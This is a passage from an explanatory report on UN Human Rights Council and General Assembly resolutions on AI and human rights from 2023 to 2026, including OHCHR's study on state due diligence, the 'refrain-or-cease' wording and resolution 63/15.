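In paragraph 7, the Council asked OHCHR to clarify states' obligations and companies' responsibilities throughout the life cycle of digital technologies, and to identify gaps in how they carry them out. OHCHR published the study, A/HRC/62/33, on 18 June 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The request did not mention AI, but OHCHR made it the subject of the study. OHCHR also focused on states, whose obligations had received less attention than companies' responsibilities.

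García Salamanca sets out the legal argument in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*. OHCHR treated human rights due diligence, best known as a process for companies, as a duty of states that is much older than AI. It cited the Trail Smelter arbitration, about fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States, and the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for not warning ships about mines in its waters. Both cases concern harm to another state. For a standard centred on people's rights, OHCHR relied more on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which issued an advisory opinion on the climate emergency in May 2025.

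In that opinion the court described "enhanced due diligence", which requires a state to assess future risks using the best available science and to provide independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedies. OHCHR applied the same standard to AI. The duty begins when harm is foreseeable, even if no official knew about it. Since researchers have documented algorithmic bias and automated errors for years, a government cannot easily claim that it could not have foreseen them.

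OHCHR identified four features of AI that make due diligence harder:

- **Opacity.** People often cannot tell how a system reached a result, and interactions between several AI agents make this worse.
- **Scale.** An automated decision can affect a whole population. In a benefits system with a million claimants, an error rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 wrong decisions.
- **Dependence on data.** Developers collect personal data on a large scale, and systems may act on correlations that have no causal basis.
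- **Fragmented supply chains.** Hardware makers, cloud providers, data brokers and data labellers may work in different countries, so that no single government oversees the whole system. Exploitative working conditions in data labelling can escape regulation in this way.

According to García Salamanca, OHCHR argued that these features increase a state's responsibility. A government that chooses to use an opaque system has to find out more about it before relying on it.

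The recommendations are much more concrete than resolution 59/11. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that OHCHR wants governments to require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in use. Governments should publish their assessments and keep public registers of the AI systems they use. People should be able to challenge AI-assisted decisions, have a human review them and obtain a remedy. OHCHR also wants governments to remove legal barriers to justice, such as excessive claims of trade secrecy.

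OHCHR paid particular attention to public procurement. Governments often buy AI from companies, and their purchasing rules may contain no binding human rights standards, even where the law requires public authorities to assess their own systems. OHCHR recommended independent assessments and contract terms that hold suppliers accountable. For companies more generally, it supported a "smart mix" of binding rules and incentives, citing the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act among its examples. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* adds that this regulation should cover data brokers and infrastructure providers as well as developers.

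OHCHR also made the refrain-or-cease wording more specific. It named law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare administration and military applications as areas where governments may need to apply the precautionary principle. It said that a government that cannot effectively reduce the risks should not deploy the system, or should prohibit the use altogether. García Salamanca concludes that this in effect requires the state to show that a system is safe, instead of leaving affected people to prove that it has harmed them. That would be a considerable change in practice, because people who lose a benefit or a visa rarely have access to the system behind the decision.

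OHCHR's study thus brought back much of what the Council left out of resolution 59/11, including detailed provisions on transparency, oversight and remedies. But states had negotiated and adopted the 2023 list, whereas the study is OHCHR's interpretation of the law. García Salamanca also points out that OHCHR proposed no way to enforce these duties against a government that lacks the will or technical capacity to carry them out. OHCHR's final recommendation is that governments use its advisory service, which works only on request and depends on voluntary funding.

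### The meetings

In paragraph 6, the Council asked OHCHR to hold regular online meetings of UN human rights bodies and other UN organisations that work on digital technology, to share information and reduce duplication. The Council did not set a number of meetings or ask for a report on them, so governments have no fixed occasion to check whether the meetings are useful.

OHCHR must hold the multi-stakeholder meeting before the UN Human Rights Council's sixty-fourth session. That session should open in early 2027 under the usual calendar, so the deadline had not passed by early December 2026. The Council asked OHCHR to invite states, UN bodies, national human rights institutions, technology companies, engineers, academics and NGOs. Participants are to exchange experience with national laws, consider the analytical study and discuss how to put existing obligations into practice.

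OHCHR then has to submit a summary report. The Arabic draft gives the deadline as the forty-sixth session, which is clearly an error because that session took place in 2021. The digits in 64 were probably reversed.

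## AI in General Assembly resolutions and other Council resolutions, 2023 to 2026

The Council took the refrain-or-cease wording in resolution 59/11 from the UN General Assembly. Both bodies have also dealt with AI in resolutions on privacy, development, free expression and the protection of activists. Some of these texts are more detailed or more demanding than those in the Council's biennial series. In October 2026 the Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first devoted entirely to AI.

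### The Assembly's membership and remit

All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, while only 47 sit on the Council at a time. A state that has left the Council, as India had by 2025, can still vote on every Assembly resolution. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are no more binding on governments than the Council's, but they have the authority of a body in which every government takes part.

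The Assembly deals with development, security and the UN's budget as well as human rights, so it can treat AI mainly as an economic subject. Its Third Committee negotiates most human rights texts each autumn, and the full Assembly usually adopts them in December.

### How the refrain-or-cease wording developed

The idea predates the Assembly's wording. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report to the Council on how governments and companies use AI, recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. It also recommended halting the sale and use of other high-risk systems until adequate safeguards were in place.

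Governments moved towards this position in 2023. In July, the UN Human Rights Council called some risks "unacceptable" in resolution 53/29 but did not propose a ban. In October, it adopted resolution 54/21, *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023), and acknowledged that some applications "may not be compatible with international human rights law". In December, the UN General Assembly used firmer wording in the preamble of resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), recognising that certain applications of digital technologies "are not compatible" with that law.

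In paragraph 20 of the same resolution, the Assembly called upon states and, where applicable, other stakeholders to "refrain from or cease the use" of such AI applications and of those that pose "undue risks". This closely resembles OHCHR's 2021 advice, but the Assembly did not use the word "ban". A ban usually needs a law that applies to everyone in a country, whereas a government can begin to follow the Assembly's call by changing what its own agencies use.

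The Assembly repeated the call twice in 2024, with different wording each time, before the Council included it in resolution 59/11.

| Resolution | Verb and addressee | What should stop | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly 78/213, December 2023 | "Calls upon" states and, where applicable, other stakeholders | AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks | "Unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place |
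| Assembly 78/265, March 2024 | Calls on states and other stakeholders | AI systems that meet either description, with emphasis on people in vulnerable situations | None |
| Assembly 79/175, December 2024 | "Encourages" states and all relevant stakeholders | AI applications that meet either description, with emphasis on privacy | "Unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place |
| Council 59/11, July 2025 | Calls on states and, where appropriate, other stakeholders | AI applications that meet either description | "Unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place |

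The March 2024 version is the strictest because it has no exception for safeguards. Its term "systems", used instead of "applications", could also cover a whole product and not only one use of it. The signatories of the joint NGO statement published by Derechos Digitales described getting such wording accepted as "an uphill battle". They urged governments to act on the wording and to use it in the Global Digital Compact negotiations.

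The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/175, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2024), is weaker because it brings back the exception and uses "encourages", which puts less pressure on governments than "calls upon". In 2025 the Council kept the exception but used "calls upon", which restored the strength of the 2023 text without going beyond it.

The Council had already used a different version in April 2025, in a resolution on human rights defenders, people who work to protect others' rights. According to ISHR, it called on governments to refrain from or cease "the use or transfer" of certain technologies, including AI applications and spyware. The fuller extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre indicates that the concern was recipients unlikely to operate them lawfully. The word "transfer" matters because a government can harm activists abroad by letting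 a company export spyware, even if its own police never use it.

### The safeguards in resolution 78/213

The refrain-or-cease wording is part of a longer paragraph that covers many of the same subjects as the AI safeguards in resolution 53/29, including due diligence, impact assessments, remedies, transparency and explainability. Both texts use the phrase "human oversight, accountability and legal responsibility". The Council had only "highlighted" these matters, but five months later the Assembly called upon states to act on them.

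The UN General Assembly also made some of the safeguards more specific. Impact assessments should be "regular" and "comprehensive", and should cover the sale and procurement of a system as well as its design and use. The Assembly encouraged governments and companies to involve everyone concerned in decisions about developing and using AI. However, it left out the audits of training data that the Council had sought, noting only in the preamble that unrepresentative, inaccurate or irrelevant data can lead to discrimination.

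The Assembly recalled "all relevant Human Rights Council resolutions" without citing resolution 53/29 by number. It also took note of OHCHR's report on technical standards, which the Council had requested in resolution 47/23. The shared phrases suggest that negotiators in New York used the text of resolution 53/29.

### Development and the new AI bodies

The United States led resolution 78/265, on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Alper (2024) reported in the Reuters article *UN General Assembly adopts first global resolution on artificial intelligence* that the Assembly adopted it unanimously, with China and more than 120 other countries as co-sponsors. The Assembly encouraged governments to safeguard human rights, protect personal data and monitor AI for risks.

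Eight months after dissociating itself from resolution 53/29, China co-sponsored the US text, which set a firmer limit on AI than anything in that resolution. This suggests that limits on AI were not its main objection in 2023. China may also have found a text about development easier to accept than one about human rights.

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's AI resolution, 78/311, without a vote. It is about capacity-building, which means helping developing countries obtain the skills and infrastructure they need to use AI. The Assembly returned to this concern in its privacy resolution that December, noting that AI divides between and within countries "continue to widen" and that developing countries struggle to keep pace.

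Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, as an annex to resolution 79/1. It provided for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. Resolution 79/325, which Telecom Live's *AI and the global rights mandate* dates to 26 August 2025, set up both bodies.

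Telecom Live also writes that resolution 79/325 "explicitly prohibits" technologies that enable mass surveillance or discrimination, which is very doubtful because an Assembly resolution of this kind cannot prohibit a technology. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, by contrast, criticises the UN's approach for "significant gaps", particularly on surveillance and military uses. The panel and the dialogue can influence governments but cannot order them to stop using a system.

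### Privacy and surveillance

The Council adopted resolution 54/21 on privacy without a vote, three months after resolution 53/29. The new resolution repeated the earlier wording on training data but was clearer about who should act. It called on governments to do more to combat discrimination by AI systems. It encouraged companies to monitor their systems throughout the life cycle, to use "representative and legally collected" training data, and to set up risk management before designing products that process personal data.

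Neither Council resolution 54/21 nor the Assembly's 2024 privacy resolution names generative AI. Resolution 54/21 repeats the list of risky uses from resolution 53/29 but drops synthetic images, and the Assembly's list has "classification" in their place. Resolution 78/213 does not mention generative AI or synthetic media either, although ChatGPT had been in use for a year when the Assembly adopted it. Negotiators were still concentrating on surveillance and automated decisions.

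The Council was firmer than the Assembly on facial recognition. It stressed in resolution 54/21 that remote biometric surveillance, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, raises "serious concerns" about proportionality. The Assembly used nearly the same sentence in 2024 but limited it to systems used "without proper and specific safeguards". A government that believes its safeguards are good can more easily decide that the Assembly's concern does not apply to it.

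Resolution 53/29 did not specify who should receive an explanation. The UN General Assembly partly answered this in the preamble of resolution 79/175, which refers to informing "individuals affected" about how and why an AI process uses their personal information. The information should be timely, simple and clear. This wording covers only personal data, but diplomats can build on it.

The Assembly listed the Council's privacy resolutions by number in resolution 79/175, along with its resolutions on human rights on the internet, the latest of which was 57/29 of October 2024. It listed none from the biennial series on digital technologies. States have continued to negotiate resolutions on privacy, internet freedom and new technologies separately, even where the wording on AI overlaps.

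Norway led the April 2025 resolution on human rights defenders. The Council adopted it by consensus, with the support of more than 50 countries, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *UN resolution to protect human-rights defenders* (2025). The Council called on governments to ensure that nobody uses facial recognition or other biometric tools for mass surveillance. ARTICLE 19, which took part in the negotiations, described this as a first for a UN resolution. The resolution is also more specific than resolutions 53/29 and 59/11 about what should stop.

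Norway took the subject to the Assembly the following year. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) reported in November that states had adopted a Norwegian-led resolution on protecting defenders in the digital age, after weeks of negotiation. The full Assembly normally has to confirm such a text in December. In 2024, the Assembly had scheduled another discussion of privacy for the same session.

### Free expression and disinformation

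AI also became part of the Council's work on free expression. The Council adopted 28 resolutions at its sixty-second session, from 15 June to 8 July 2026, according to CIVICUS's *Key highlights*. It adopted two of them, both on free expression, without opposition on 6 July.

One is about disinformation. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* explains that the Council wanted governments to counter false information without violating free expression. The other, on freedom of expression, urges governments to stop imprisoning people for media offences. It gives "significant attention" to AI, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*. The Council also condemned unlawful surveillance, censorship and the misuse of laws on cybercrime and misinformation to silence critics. Governments often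 justify such laws as protection against harmful content, so new rules on AI-generated falsehoods could be misused in the same way.

### The sixty-third session

AI was a main subject of the Council's next session, which opened on 7 September 2026. On the first day Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to set up independent verification of its safety. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that Türk also planned to write to AI companies to urge them to reduce the risks from increasingly powerful systems. Governments were also bringing competing proposals to the Council.

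China's resolution on accessibility was one of several texts with a connection to AI. The Council adopted it by consensus on 5 October. According to Global Times' *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026), China proposed it on behalf of 47 countries as a follow-up to a 2024 resolution. It covers accessibility for older people and the opportunities and challenges of AI. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, said it called on countries to prioritise "innovation, inclusiveness, openness, fairness, safety and security" in digital technology. His summary of the priorities does not include human rights due diligence or remedies. Cuba and Egypt praised the support the resolution offered to developing countries.

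Switzerland led a coalition behind two resolutions on transitional justice, which deals with the legacy of serious abuses after a war or dictatorship. In a statement republished in Ziegler's *The impact of AI on human rights* (2026), the Swiss government said AI could make a major difference in this field.

The United States had spoken in favour of resolution 53/29 and led the Assembly's first AI resolution, but President Donald Trump ended its participation in the Council in February 2025. It is unclear whether its absence changed the wording of later texts, though the Council still adopted resolutions 59/11 and 63/15 without a vote. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026) named the United States and Nicaragua as persistently failing to cooperate with the universal periodic review.

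### Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights

On 6 October 2026, the Council adopted resolution 63/15 on the implications of AI for the promotion and protection of human rights. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the law professor Yuval Shany called it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. The resolution has 23 operative paragraphs, whereas resolution 53/29 put nearly all its AI safeguards in one.

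Thirteen states from four of the UN's five regional groups co-sponsored the text, compared with 40 initial sponsors for resolution 59/11, although others may have joined later. Because there was no vote, the small number of sponsors does not show that other governments opposed it.

The long preamble begins with existing sources of rules and guidance, including the two main human rights covenants, the Guiding Principles, the Global Digital Compact, UNESCO's recommendations and earlier Council resolutions. It also refers to the work of the Assembly's new bodies, citing the scientific panel's preliminary report and the 2026 Global Dialogue.

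In the preamble, the Council also said that AI may improve health care, education, research, access to information and development. But it may threaten privacy, free expression, participation in public affairs, decent working conditions and protection from discrimination and violence. The Council paid particular attention to children and victims of racism. It raised AI's effects on the environment, cultural diversity and "low-resources languages", for which developers have little training data. Chatbots may work much worse in these languages, which can leave speakers with poorer access to services.

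The last part of the preamble restores several safeguards that the Council had left out of resolution 59/11 or reduced to general wording. It refers to explainability, accountability, effective remedies and "meaningful human oversight". The word "meaningful" improves on the earlier texts, since an official who approves every automated decision without checking it could hardly meet that standard. The Council also supported due diligence and impact assessments by governments and companies. For developing countries, it called for training, technology transfer and access to open models, which others can download and adapt.

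In the operative part, the Council reaffirmed that international law applies to the design, development, use and governance of AI, so military AI is not exempt merely because the technology is new. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI, the applicable law may include humanitarian law, which regulates armed conflict, as well as human rights law and the principles of the UN Charter.

The Council called upon governments to consider human rights when they develop AI rules, and to take "appropriate measures" against harm. It said they should also ensure access to information about AI systems and help other countries take part in regulation, but that the rules should take account of different national contexts and capacities. This gives poorer countries some necessary flexibility, but it also lets governments choose different levels of protection, whereas Türk had asked for common limits.

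ISHR published a civil society statement that welcomed the resolution's attention to economic and social rights and the environment, and the Council's recognition that AI development and the wealth it creates are highly concentrated. The signatories wanted stronger wording on how AI increases risks for historically marginalised groups, and asked the resolution's core group to examine environmental harm in more depth.

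Their main regret was that the text does not sufficiently address AI-enabled surveillance or freedom of assembly and association. The Council had already adopted firmer wording on surveillance in its 2023 privacy resolution and its 2025 resolution on human rights defenders. Those two resolutions still give governments more guidance on the Council's position on facial recognition at protests.
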